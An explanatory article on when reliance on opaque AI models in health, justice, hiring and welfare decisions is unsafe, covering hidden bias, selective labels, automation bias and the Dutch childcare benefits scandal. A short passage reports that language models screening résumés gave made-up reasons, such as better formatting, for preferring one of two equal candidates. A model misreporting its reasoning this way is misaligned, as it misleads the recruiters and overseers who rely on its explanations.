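# When is it unsafe to rely on opaque AI models in sensitive decisions?

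## What does it mean to rely on an opaque model?

An AI model is a computer program that turns information about a case into an output that someone can act on, such as a number, a label or written advice. Hospitals use models to identify patients who may be developing sepsis, courts to estimate whether a defendant will offend again, employers to sort job applications, and welfare offices to choose which claims to investigate. These uses are sensitive, meaning that a wrong output can harm someone's health or deprive them of liberty, income, work or a legal right. A model is opaque if the people who rely on it cannot follow how it turns inputs into outputs, because the process is secret, too complex, or both.

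People often rely on things they do not understand. Few patients could explain how a blood test works, and most doctors could not build the machine that runs it. This reliance is reasonable because somebody has checked the results and errors tend to come to light. When an opaque model is used in a sensitive application, either condition can fail without anyone noticing.

### Where the opacity comes from

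In 2016 the researcher Jenna Burrell identified three sources of opacity in machine-learning systems, and later writers have largely kept her division. As *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) restates it, an owner may keep a system secret, the people who encounter it may be unable to read code, or the program may process information in a way that does not match human reasoning. A risk score and a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text to generate text, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude) can both be opaque, but for different reasons.

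COMPAS, a score that American courts have used to estimate the risk of reoffending, is opaque mostly because it is secret. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) report in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* that its maker, Northpointe, collects 137 variables through a questionnaire and groups them into subscales such as "history of violence". The program multiplies each subscale, the defendant's current age and their age at first arrest by weights, then adds up the results. Anyone who had the weights could do this sum on paper, but Northpointe's documentation gives only the letter "w" in place of the numbers. Rudin and her colleagues tried to reconstruct the calculation from records in Broward County, Florida. Northpointe had described a score that changes with age at a constant rate, but the scores they plotted seemed to fall steeply with age among the young and more gently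 later on. They could not confirm whether the description was wrong, because only the company can see the whole calculation, and this kind of secrecy can let a wrong description go uncorrected for years.

Owners usually defend secrecy by arguing that competitors would copy the model, or that the people it scores would game it. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) finds both arguments weaker than they sound, because a public body that commissions a model has already paid for the research through the contract, and people can't change their age or criminal record to get a better score. Some firms would still rather leave a market than disclose their code. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2019) describes how the voting-machine maker Diebold refused in 2005 to deposit its source code with an agency approved by North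 Carolina's election board, fought the requirement in court, and eventually left the state.

Companies that develop language models mostly withhold how they built them and what has resulted from their use, since there is no short formula to hide. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers out of 100 on what they disclose. The average was about 41, down from 58 a year earlier, but the size of the fall is hard to interpret because the indicators and the set of companies changed between editions. Training data and computing power were among the least disclosed topics. Some companies that let people download their models also disclose little. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three influential developers of open models, averaged only 30. A hospital that buys a tool running on such a model may have no way to find out whether the training data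 included patients like its own.

Complexity separates the two kinds of model more sharply. COMPAS is complicated mainly because it has so many inputs, any of which a clerk could mistype. Such complexity is unnecessary, because researchers have built models from age and counts of past crimes that predict reoffending just as accurately. Rudin and colleagues note that a judge could memorise these models. People can still make mistakes with a simple model. The Public Safety Assessment, another American risk score, is entirely public and has nine factors. According to *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017), people have still miscalculated it in serious criminal trials, but a defence lawyer can redo the calculation.

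Nobody can usefully retrace the calculations of a large language model, because its behaviour depends on billions of numbers adjusted during training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) observes that people specify how the model learns but not what it learns. It calls the difference between what models do and what anyone understands about how they do it the "interpretability gap", and warns that this gap may widen as models grow. Models also draw their output from a probability distribution, so the same question can produce different answers. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) treats the resulting opacity as a lasting property of such systems that better documentation would not remove. Many recent models generate intermediate steps before the final answer, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) links to better performance in mathematics, coding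 and science. When a user can read these steps, the text is called a reasoning trace. It may or may not show what drove the answer, even though it looks like an account of how the model got from input to output.

Scholars disagree about how much technical complexity matters. Cofone and Strandburg think people overstate its importance, because the owner of even the most complex model can still disclose the model's objective, the character of its training data and its error rates. They seem clearly right about error rates, since one can count a model's mistakes without understanding them. But an error rate doesn't explain any particular output, and a doctor or judge wants that explanation when considering whether the output is a mistake.

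The remaining source of opacity is the user. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, distinguish systems that are opaque in principle, which no human can understand, from systems that are opaque only in practice, because a particular user lacks the training or the time. A published risk score may be opaque in practice to a defendant but clear to a statistician the defendant hires. Wood and Rebera consider large language models opaque in both senses. Even an expert with full access may run out of time, because developers can retrain a system within weeks or months and make a review obsolete before anyone finishes it. Users may also never notice that they need expertise, because anyone can type a question and read a fluent reply.

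The remedy for opacity depends on its source. *The Tyranny of Data?* (2016) proposed legislation in favour of open-source systems to counter secrecy, education and independent experts to counter lack of skill, and simpler models to counter complexity, though it warned that simpler models might be less accurate. They appear to lose almost no accuracy in predicting reoffending, but no simple model such as a nine-factor sum is available for summarising a patient's notes or answering a free-text question about a benefit claim.

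### Bias and the kinds of error

Every model makes mistakes, but a biased model makes systematic errors that affect some group more than others or depend on a feature that should not matter. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) gives the example of a model that learns to predict sepsis from hospital records in which most cases came from intensive care. Such a model may treat being in intensive care as a warning sign and underestimate the risk to patients elsewhere, regardless of their blood pressure.

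Bias is undetected when the model's owners and users do not know about it and keep acting on the output. Ordinary use may never reveal it. Cofone and Strandburg compare decision-making systems to credence goods, the economic term for goods whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using them. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) adds that a system competent enough to earn routine trust, and too opaque to challenge, may be more dangerous than one that looks broken, because organisations rarely adopt the latter. The paper offers this as a perspective and does not measure how often it happens, but it reasonably explains how a model can perform well on average and still have hidden bias.

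A model that gives yes-or-no answers can be wrong in two ways. A false positive occurs when the model flags someone it shouldn't, such as an honest claimant marked as a likely fraud. A false negative occurs when it fails to flag someone it should, such as a patient with sepsis marked as healthy. The two errors usually harm different people, but a single accuracy figure counts both equally.

The accuracy of a model's flags also depends on the base rate, which is how common the behavior it looks for is in the population. Suppose that 10,000 people claim a benefit and 1% of them, 100 people, are cheating. A model flags 90 of the cheats and 5% of the 9,900 honest claimants, or 495 people. Only about 15% of the 585 people flagged have cheated. If 20% of claimants were cheating, the same model would flag 1,800 cheats and 400 honest people, and about 82% of its flags would be correct. An official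 who learned from the second population how often flags are correct would greatly overestimate their accuracy in the first. The same problem arises with two groups within one population if their base rates differ.

When the base rate is low, a model can have high accuracy even if it detects nothing. In the example where 1% of claimants cheat, the model classifies 95% of claimants correctly. A program that never flagged anyone would classify 99% correctly but catch no cheats.

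### Reliance, and how it goes wrong

In most sensitive applications, the model advises a reviewer, such as a doctor, caseworker, recruiter or judge, who makes or approves the decision. Reliance is what the reviewer does with that advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) distinguishes reliance from trust, which is an attitude. A reviewer may have to use a model they distrust, or may report great confidence in a model and still overrule it on an important decision.

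Overreliance is following a model's advice when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. Both are failures to tell good advice from bad, so how often reviewers agree with a model is little evidence of whether they rely on it well. A reviewer who accepts everything an accurate model recommends will mostly be right, but will also pass on all its errors.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice without enough checking. It leads to errors of commission and errors of omission. In a commission error, the person acts on wrong advice, such as a false positive, even though available information contradicts it, whether or not anyone looked at that information. In an omission error, the person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, which is a false negative. Omission errors are harder to notice in an office or hospital ward because there is no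 advice on the screen to question.

In work for NASA in the 1990s, the psychologist Linda Skitka measured how often people miss events that an automated aid fails to announce and how often they follow its wrong instructions. In the first experiment in *Automation*, 80 students carried out simulated flight tasks, which included watching gauges and responding to 100 events. Half had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended responses. Skitka told them that the aid could fail and that the gauges were always accurate. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and only one of them followed none.

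Students in this experiment did better overall with the aid, giving 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 without it, so anyone judging by the total alone would have recommended the aid. They relied on it too much even though they underestimated its accuracy, guessing that it was right a little over 81% of the time when the true figure was 94%. Excessive trust may therefore not fully explain overreliance. The students were using a simulator with a scripted aid and had little at stake, so the effects may differ in size in a clinic or a court. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the wider experimental literature and also found that imperfect decision aids produce both omission and commission errors.

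### A worked example

In this invented example, a public office decides cases that each have a right answer, yes or no. Group A accounts for 80% of the cases and group B for 20%. An opaque model is right in 95% of group A's cases and 70% of group B's. Reviewers who don't see the model's advice are right in 80% of cases from either group. For now, false positives and false negatives both count simply as errors.

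The model's overall accuracy is the average over the two groups, with each group counting in proportion to its share of the cases:

0.80 × 95% + 0.20 × 70% = 76% + 14% = 90%

In 1,000 cases the numbers look like this.

| | Cases | Model wrong | Reviewers alone wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 800 | 40 | 160 |
| Group B | 200 | 60 | 40 |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 200 |

The model's owner can truthfully say that it is right in 90% of cases, compared with 80% for people, and so makes half as many mistakes. But group B, which makes up a fifth of the cases, bears 60 of the model's 100 errors, when it would have borne 40 without the model.

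## How can a model be biased without anyone noticing?

The office in the worked example could find the model's 60 errors in group B by sorting its cases by group and comparing each output with the right answer. Real offices often have only records of what somebody measured, tested or decided in the past. A model that agrees with those records will look accurate even where the records mislead.

### The wrong target

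Developers train a model to predict a recorded quantity, called the target or label. If the records don't contain what they care about, they use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. The best-documented case is a commercial score that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people a year. The score was meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but it predicted patients' medical costs instead.

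Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, had unusual access to this score's inputs, its target and what later happened to the patients. The patients included 6,079 Black and 43,539 White people at a large academic hospital. The score did not use race. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically for the programme, and Black patients at that threshold had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

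Anyone who checked the score against costs would have found little wrong. One standard check is calibration, which asks whether people with the same score have the same average outcome whichever group they belong to. For a score R and an outcome Y, the condition is:

average of Y given R, for Black patients = average of Y given R, for White patients

The score roughly passed a check for racial bias in predicting cost. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. It failed when the check used illness instead, because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers to care, including transport, competing demands from work and distrust of the health system. When equally ill people cost different amounts, a model that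 predicts cost accurately will underestimate illness in the group that costs less.

To estimate how much this mattered, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used how ill each patient turned out to be, which a working model has to predict, so the researchers also trained new models on the hospital's data. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions. This comparison is probably a better guide than the simulation to what changing the target can achieve in practice. The highest-risk group accounted for 16.5% of all costs under the cost model and 12.1% under the health model, so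 a buyer who compared the models on this measure would have preferred the more biased one.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. When it changed the target to a combination of health and cost, the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients with the same score fell by 84%. The fix was simple, but someone had to compare the score with health first. The doctors who made many of the enrolment decisions had not corrected for the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected if enrolment had followed the score without regard to race, and the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

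### Shortcuts in medical images

A shortcut is a pattern that helps a model predict the label in the training data but has no clinical basis. Shortcuts are harder to spot than the choice of target, which a developer makes and can write down, because the model picks them up during training. *Drop the shortcuts* cites work by DeGrave and colleagues on models that detected COVID-19 from chest X-rays and could exploit a small marker on the image. If one hospital treats sicker patients and marks its images differently, a model can easily predict the disease by recognising the hospital, but this stops working when someone uses the model elsewhere.

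A patient's race can also serve as a shortcut. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict patients' self-reported race from images alone. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen member of a class above a randomly chosen non-member, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The models scored 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms.

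The obvious explanations did not account for the models' ability to tell race from the images. Predicting race from body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and predicting it from diagnoses gave at most 0.61. The models still beat chance on images reduced to 4 by 4 pixels, and in most cases they performed nearly as well with one ninth of an image as with all of it. Radiologists generally believe they cannot tell race from such images, so a radiologist checking the models' work would not suspect that the models can.

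It is less clear how far this extends beyond X-rays and scans. *Bias in vital signs?* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) found that models can learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone. But *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that models using heart ultrasound videos predicted age and sex well and race poorly. Their limited success with race seemed to come from other characteristics that differ between racial groups in the data.

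A model that can recognise race doesn't necessarily use it to diagnose disease. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, looked for a link by training 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston. Models that encoded more demographic information tended to have larger gaps between groups in how often they missed disease, with correlations from 0.59 (for sex, in detecting a collapsed lung) to 0.82 (for age, in deciding that an X-ray showed nothing wrong).

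A correlation can have other causes, and *Refined Exclusion in Medical AI* lists several, including differences in how common a disease is, how hospitals take the images and where developers set the threshold for a positive result. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) comes closer to a causal test. It erased the simplest (linear) traces of demographics from the internal representations of chest X-ray models, and the gap between age groups in missed disease then shrank. More complex traces remained, so the experiment cannot show how much of the gap came from demographic shortcuts in total.

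Developers can train models to avoid shortcuts, and this works well on data from the same source as the training data. Yang and colleagues trained models to detect an enlarged heart. With ordinary training, the rate of missed cases differed by 20 percentage points between the oldest and youngest adults. Better training methods closed this gap with little loss of accuracy.

Improvements in fairness often failed to carry over to other hospitals. In five of the 16 combinations of disease and demographic attribute that the team examined, models that were fairer on the original data tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in three more the relationship was weak. One model trained on Stanford data was almost equally likely to declare an ill man or an ill woman healthy. On the Boston data, this error became 3.9 percentage points more common among women and 0.8 points more common among men. A good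 fairness report therefore mostly shows a hospital buying the model how fair it is for the developer's patients. The problem was still open in 2026, when *Stride-Net* described fairness repairs for chest X-ray models as often inconsistent or brittle across datasets and settings.

### Outcomes that nobody recorded

To check a model, its owner needs to know what happened to people, but an earlier decision often determines whether anyone finds out. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains this through bail. If a judge releases a defendant, the court later learns whether that person came to trial or committed another crime. If the judge detains the defendant, nobody learns what that person would have done if released. In this problem, called selective labels, the true outcome is known only for people who received a certain decision. *From Biased Selective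 Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists research on the same problem in medical testing, child welfare, hiring, policing and credit.

Statisticians usually correct an unrepresentative sample by giving more weight to the kinds of people it underrepresents. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that such corrections often fail, even when the records contain everything the decision-maker knew. For example, if judges detain every defendant of a certain kind, the sample contains no released defendants of that kind to give more weight to.

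Developers of medical models often assume that patients without a test result are healthy. Suppose that 10% of patients in each of two groups have an infection, and that doctors test half of one group and 30% of the other, choosing whom to test at random. The records will show infections in 5% of the first group and 3% of the second. A model can reproduce these figures perfectly, and pass every check against the records, while wrongly predicting that the less-tested group is healthier.

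Testing rates do differ by race, though by less than in this example. *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias* (Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues, 2024) compares Black and White emergency patients at two American teaching hospitals, matched by age, sex, main complaint and urgency score. At the Boston hospital, doctors ordered blood cultures, which detect serious infections, for 10.3% of the White patients and 9.5% of the Black patients. They ordered troponin tests, which detect heart damage, for 17.2% of the White patients and 19.3% of the Black patients. Bias resulting from these differences could therefore favour different groups depending on the disease a model predicts. The study could not establish why doctors ordered the tests, so it doesn't show which group received the right amount of testing.

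Leaving out the untested patients creates a different problem. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) found it with heart disease. Doctors can confirm some blockages only by passing a catheter into the heart's arteries, so they do this only for patients who worry them. Some of these patients have a normal electrocardiogram (ECG), the tracing of the heart's electrical activity. Their doctors ordered the catheter test for another reason, such as symptoms or a blood result, which the input to an ECG-only model does not include.

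In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients with normal ECGs, 50 have a heart problem that the tracing doesn't show. Doctors notice other signs and test 45 of these 50. They also test 95 of the 950 healthy patients.

| | Heart problem | Well | Share with a heart problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| Untested | 5 | 855 | 0.6% |

A model trained on the tested patients learns that nearly a third of people with a normal ECG have a heart problem. It may then rank people with a normal ECG above people whose ECGs show mild signs of disease. This ranking is wrong for untested patients, because doctors have already found most of the heart problems that a normal ECG had hidden.

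Schubert and colleagues saw this reversal in real data. They trained three models on patients who had undergone catheterisation, to predict who would need a blocked artery opened or bypassed. Among such patients, the models had AUCs of 0.740 to 0.770. They then applied the models to emergency patients who had received neither this test nor a stress test, and compared the scores with major heart events and deaths in the next 30 days. The AUCs were 0.381 to 0.478, which is worse than chance. The comparison is imperfect because the two groups had different outcomes, and a heart event does not prove that doctors missed a blockage. But models trained only on types of heart attack that tend to show on an ECG did much better on the same untested patients, with AUCs of 0.680 to 0.709, which suggests that the choice of outcome alone cannot explain the failure. A developer who evaluated the original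 models only on patients with a confirmed diagnosis would have seen only the good results.

Selective labels can bias a model for or against the group that people treated more harshly, depending on how the developer handles the missing outcomes. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) considers police searches, where officers learn whether someone is carrying contraband only if they search them. If officers search members of one group on weaker suspicion, a smaller share of those searches will find contraband, and a model trained only on searches will tend to rate that group as lower risk. If the developer instead counts everyone the police did not search as innocent, the model will tend to rate the heavily searched group as higher risk.

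### Averages that hide a group

Even with a correct outcome for every case, an overall accuracy figure can hide the fact that a model is getting worse for one group. Suppose the developer of the model in the worked example releases an update that raises accuracy from 95% to 97.5% for group A and lowers it from 70% to 60% for group B:

0.80 × 97.5% + 0.20 × 60% = 78% + 12% = 90%

Overall accuracy has not changed, but in 1,000 cases group A's errors have fallen from 40 to 20 and group B's have risen from 60 to 80. The smaller a group is, the less its errors affect the average. If group B made up only 2% of cases, the original model could be wrong about every member of it and still be right in about 93% of all cases.

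Separate accuracy figures for each group can still hide which kind of error the model makes. Suppose 100 of group B's 200 cases deserve a yes. The original model's 60 errors could all be wrongful refusals, or they could be 30 wrongful refusals and 30 wrongful approvals. Accuracy in group B is 70% either way, but the office turns away 60% of the people it should help in the first scenario and 30% in the second.

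AUC, the usual summary of performance in medical studies, has a related weakness. It averages over every threshold at which a hospital might act, but a hospital acts at a particular one, as *AI without representation is just inequity at scale* points out. *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography* reports that Glocker and colleagues tested models at a fixed threshold, chosen to give an overall false-positive rate of 20%. Compared with the average across groups, the models were 10.7% to 11.6% worse at detecting fluid around the lungs in Black patients and 6.8% to 7.8% worse at recognising a clear X-ray in women.

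The gap is larger for skin images. According to *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, Benčević and colleagues found that models that outline skin lesions scored 0.904 on light skin and 0.744 on dark skin, where 1 means the outline matches the true lesion exactly. If 5% of the test images showed dark skin, the average would be 0.896, close to the score for light skin alone.

A model can match experts on average and still be more biased than they are. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, compared a chest X-ray model called CheXzero with three radiologists on 666 images. The model detected three conditions at least as well as the radiologists, but the rate at which it missed disease varied more between demographic groups than theirs did. In the study's largest dataset, it was more likely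 to declare ill patients healthy if they were women, Black or under 40, and even more likely if they were Black women. CheXzero showed this bias even though it had learned from images and their accompanying reports, without anyone labelling diseases for it.

### Decisions that become the next training data

Organisations often retrain a model on recent records. If the model influenced those records, they can include its errors as correct answers, and the more often reviewers followed the model, the more accurate it appears when tested against the records. In the worked example, suppose that reviewers follow the model in every case and the office stores their decisions as the right answers. The model's 60 errors in group B are then recorded as correct decisions. A new model trained on these records will learn to repeat the errors, and anyone who tests the old model against the records will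 find that it was right 100% of the time. If reviewers had overturned 20 of the 60 errors and changed nothing else, the model would appear to be right in 90% of group B's cases, when the true figure is 70%.

A model can also influence where an organisation looks. Suppose a welfare office covers two districts with the same number of claimants, and 5% of claimants in each are cheating. For historical reasons, the office makes 600 checks in the north and 400 in the south, and finds 30 cheats in the north and 20 in the south. A model trained on these counts will estimate that 60% of the fraud is in the north and recommend making 60% of next year's checks there. Next year's results will look the same and appear to confirm the estimate. If the office instead sends every inspector to the district with the most recorded fraud, it will find no fraud in the south. Dividing the cheats found by the number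 of checks would have shown in the first year that the districts had the same rate of fraud, but people who see only a count of detected fraud may not think to do this.

The evidence is better for the conditions that start such loops than for how far the loops go. Obermeyer and colleagues note that models used in policing predict recorded crime, which partly reflects how closely the police watch each group. Chang and colleagues warn that acting on models trained with unequal test results could reinforce undertesting. Their study demonstrates the initial imbalance, but they did not follow a model through retraining, so the loop remains an inference.

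### Language models that give the right answer to the wrong question

A language model's answers to questions about a group may be a poor guide to what it does when given a task. Asking such questions is the simplest way to look for prejudice, but developers train their models to answer them acceptably.

A model can describe a group favourably when asked about it directly and still be biased against its members, as Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues showed in 2024 in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. They gave models, including GPT-4, short texts in either African American English or standard American English and asked for judgements about the writer, without mentioning race. The newer models mostly chose favourable descriptions when asked directly about African Americans, but they described people who wrote in the dialect far more negatively and matched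 them with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical criminal trials, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants whose statement was in African American English and 62.1% of those whose statement was in standard American English. Training on human feedback, which developers use to make models helpful and inoffensive, had improved the direct answers without removing the prejudice against the dialect.

*Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extended the result beyond dialect. The researchers adapted psychological tests of implicit bias for eight models and found stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. When asked to assign two people to two roles, the models tended to suggest that the woman study humanities and the man study science.

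Names can also bias how models rank job applicants. In a 2024 study, Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan changed only the names on real résumés and had three models rank them by how closely the text matched a job description. The models favoured names associated with White people in 85.1% of comparisons and names associated with women in 11.1%.

Tests published in 2026 still find differences, but often in the other direction. In *BiasLab*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked ten models in 12 languages whether they agreed with statements about the workplace, and reversed each statement so that the wording would not decide the answer. Across 43,200 responses, all ten models favoured female managers over male ones and older workers over younger ones. However, these were direct questions, and the earlier experiments give good reason to doubt that the answers predict how a model will treat an actual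 applicant.

Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, tested nine models on résumé screening. They used 186 real job descriptions to generate pairs of equally qualified résumés with different wording, then added signs of race and gender. Some signs were names and others were explicit, such as an award from a professional association for a particular group. The models could decline to choose, which was the right answer. With explicit signs, they wrongly preferred a White man in 14% of the relevant pairs, compared with an average of 24% for Black men, Black women and White women. When the researchers forced a choice, the models selected White men least often overall. However, GPT-5 selected the groups at nearly equal rates, and the differences shrank or reversed for a sales job that required German. When one candidate was clearly better qualified,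 the models overrated the weaker candidate at similar rates whatever that person's race or gender.

Castleman and colleagues suggest that developers may have overcorrected for the older bias. That is plausible, but their results are not directly comparable with Wilson and Caliskan's. Wilson and Caliskan tested models that score the similarity of two texts, while Castleman and colleagues tested models that read two résumés and pick one, so the kind of model may explain some of the reversal. All nine models also date from 2025 or earlier, and neither 2026 study varied dialect, so they don't show whether Hofmann's result still holds. Details irrelevant to the job can still change a model's choice, in a direction that depends on the model and the job.

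A recruiter would struggle to notice this from the model's explanation of its choice. Castleman and colleagues read a selection of the models' short justifications for their choices. Some correctly described the candidates as equally qualified but then gave a made-up reason to prefer one, such as better formatting, when the two résumés had much the same format.

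## What has happened where such models were relied on?

When an organisation acts on a model's advice and someone is harmed, the cause may be a biased model, overly harsh rules, or staff who used the advice carelessly. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal involved all three, and official inquiries have documented it well enough to tell them apart. In the more recent American cases, much of the evidence still comes from people who are suing or campaigning.

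### Childcare benefits in the Netherlands

The Dutch state pays parents part of their childcare costs in advance and later works out what they were entitled to. From April 2013 to November 2019, the benefits office, then part of the tax authority, ran a model every month to choose which applications for childcare and housing benefit an official should check by hand. Amnesty International explains in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that developers built the model by comparing past applications classed as correct with others classed as incorrect. The model gave each new application points for several dozen risk factors, including whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The highest-scoring applications went to an official, who made the decision but could not see why the score was high.

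A high score could do so much damage because of the law officials then applied. The Venice Commission, which advises European states on constitutional law, examined it in its *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens* (2021). Parents had to pay part of the childcare costs themselves, and those who could not prove they had done so had to repay the whole year's benefit, even if they had acted in good faith. Some had received about €30,000 a year, and the office could reclaim benefits from the previous five years. The highest administrative court approved this all-or-nothing approach until October 2019.

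Between 2012 and 2019 the office also judged some 25,000 to 35,000 people to have acted with malice or gross negligence. This judgement was unjustified in 94% of cases, for example because there was no clear evidence or nobody had told the parents the grounds. According to Amnesty International, the office applied the label automatically to supposed fraudsters who owed more than €3,000 and then refused to let them repay in instalments.

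The model influenced who faced these rules. *Hadden de werkwijzen van de Belastingdienst/Toeslagen discriminerende effecten?*, by the Dutch human rights institute (College voor de Rechten van de Mens), compared people of foreign and Dutch origin who received childcare benefit in 2014 and 2018. The table gives the rate for people of foreign origin divided by the rate for people of Dutch origin.

| What happened to the recipient | 2014 | 2018 |
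|---|---|---|
| The model picked them for a check | 8.39 | 5.74 |
| A rule for large benefits picked them | 5.60 | 3.52 |
| A special fraud team investigated them | 16.10 | team closed |
| Officials checked them before the final award | 1.60 | 1.19 |
| Officials gave them the label of malice or gross negligence | 6.99 | 5.08 |

These are simple comparisons, so they don't show how much of each gap was due to origin itself and how much to income or family circumstances. The institute treated them as grounds to presume indirect discrimination, but the office could still rebut that presumption in individual cases.

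The fraud team, which people directed, had a ratio almost twice as high as the model's. The Venice Commission reports that the team assumed 80% of the parents it investigated were "bad" and 20% "good". In its best-known investigation, which targeted a childminding agency, the team stopped the benefits of whole groups of parents and eventually found no fraud. The rule for large benefits did not mention origin. The state paid up to 96% of childcare costs for poor families and about a third for rich ones, so a large benefit was a proxy for a low income. This is probably why the rule picked so many people of foreign origin.

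The benefits office published its own study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), and two outside professors checked the method and results. Office staff compared 1,200 files picked by the model with 1,200 picked in other ways, and found no sign that officials were harsher on the first group. Excluding files chosen because they belonged to known victims, the state later recognised the applicant as a victim of the scandal in 146 of 500 childcare files picked by the model and 145 of 500 picked by the rule for large benefits. The comparison group for housing benefit was unsuitable, and the study did not examine whether the model had picked the right people. But the results suggest that the model did harm mainly by sending people into a harsh process, and that people selected in other ways fared about as badly.

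Officials reduced or stopped the benefit in 60% to 70% of the nearly 93,000 applications that the model picked. These cuts are weak evidence that the applications were wrong, or that the model was accurate, because an official could also stop a benefit when a parent had not answered a letter. In the sample of childcare files picked by the model, the office wrote to 448 applicants and got no complete reply from 221. It sent a reminder to only 71 of those, although the law required one before it stopped a payment. A model trained on such decisions may learn to pick out people who struggle with official letters.

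Outsiders exposed the discrimination. NL Times reports that at the end of 2016 a childminding agency in Eindhoven noticed that a tax official had a spreadsheet listing parents' second nationality. A daycare centre in Almere complained that almost all the parents who had lost their benefits were of foreign origin. In 2017 the data protection authority asked the office whether it recorded second nationalities, and the office denied it. That year the tax authority's chief legal adviser warned of serious problems in an internal memo, which parliament did not receive in full until December 2020.

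In July 2020 the data protection authority concluded that the office had processed nationality in an unlawful and discriminatory way. The authority's chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, said in NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020), "We were misled several times." The office abandoned the model that month, seven years after introducing it.

The government resigned in January 2021, having promised at least €30,000 to every parent wrongly accused of fraud. The authority fined the tax office €2.7 million that December (Dutch News, *Tax office fined €2.7m for discriminating against dual national families*, 2021). In 2024, a parliamentary inquiry warned that the same thing could happen again unless officials changed how they regarded people's constitutional rights (Dutch News, *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives*, 2024).

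### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

In 2021 the city of Amsterdam set out to build a model that would choose welfare applications for investigation without repeating these mistakes. The city described the model, called Smart Check, in the public Dutch Algorithm Register. Smart Check used 15 pieces of information about each applicant. Before the pilot, the city claimed that Smart Check chose applications better than staff did and treated groups more equally than existing practice on almost all sensitive characteristics, including age, nationality and country of birth.

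Smart Check was also much less opaque than most models. *Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, from the newsletter The Digital Speaker, identifies it as an explainable boosting machine, which mostly adds up a separate contribution from each input, so a person can see how much each one counted. By the newsletter's account, early versions wrongly singled out migrants and men. The developers corrected for this by changing how much weight each past case had in training, and the model then wrongly singled out Dutch nationals and women.

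The city tried the revised model on real applications. According to a summary published by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, some bias remained, including against women, and the city dropped the project. MIT Technology Review, which investigated Smart Check with Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, reports that the model was neither fair nor effective in the pilot. The bias correction had worked on old data but failed on new applicants, much as corrections to chest X-ray models often fail at other hospitals.

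Dropping the model did not necessarily make welfare checks fair. The Digital Speaker also reports that the city's caseworkers, who went on choosing whom to investigate, were biased in similar ways. NL Times reports that a Dutch commission has since warned of "a considerable risk of lasting social damage" if the government continues data-driven profiling without strong safeguards.

### Arrests after face recognition matches

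Police use face recognition software to look for suspects. It compares a photograph from the scene with a database of faces and returns the most similar ones. In August 2024 police in Florida arrested Robert Dillon of Fort Myers on suspicion of trying to lure a child at a fast-food restaurant in Jacksonville Beach, over 300 miles away. Prosecutors later dropped the case, and Dillon sued in June 2026.

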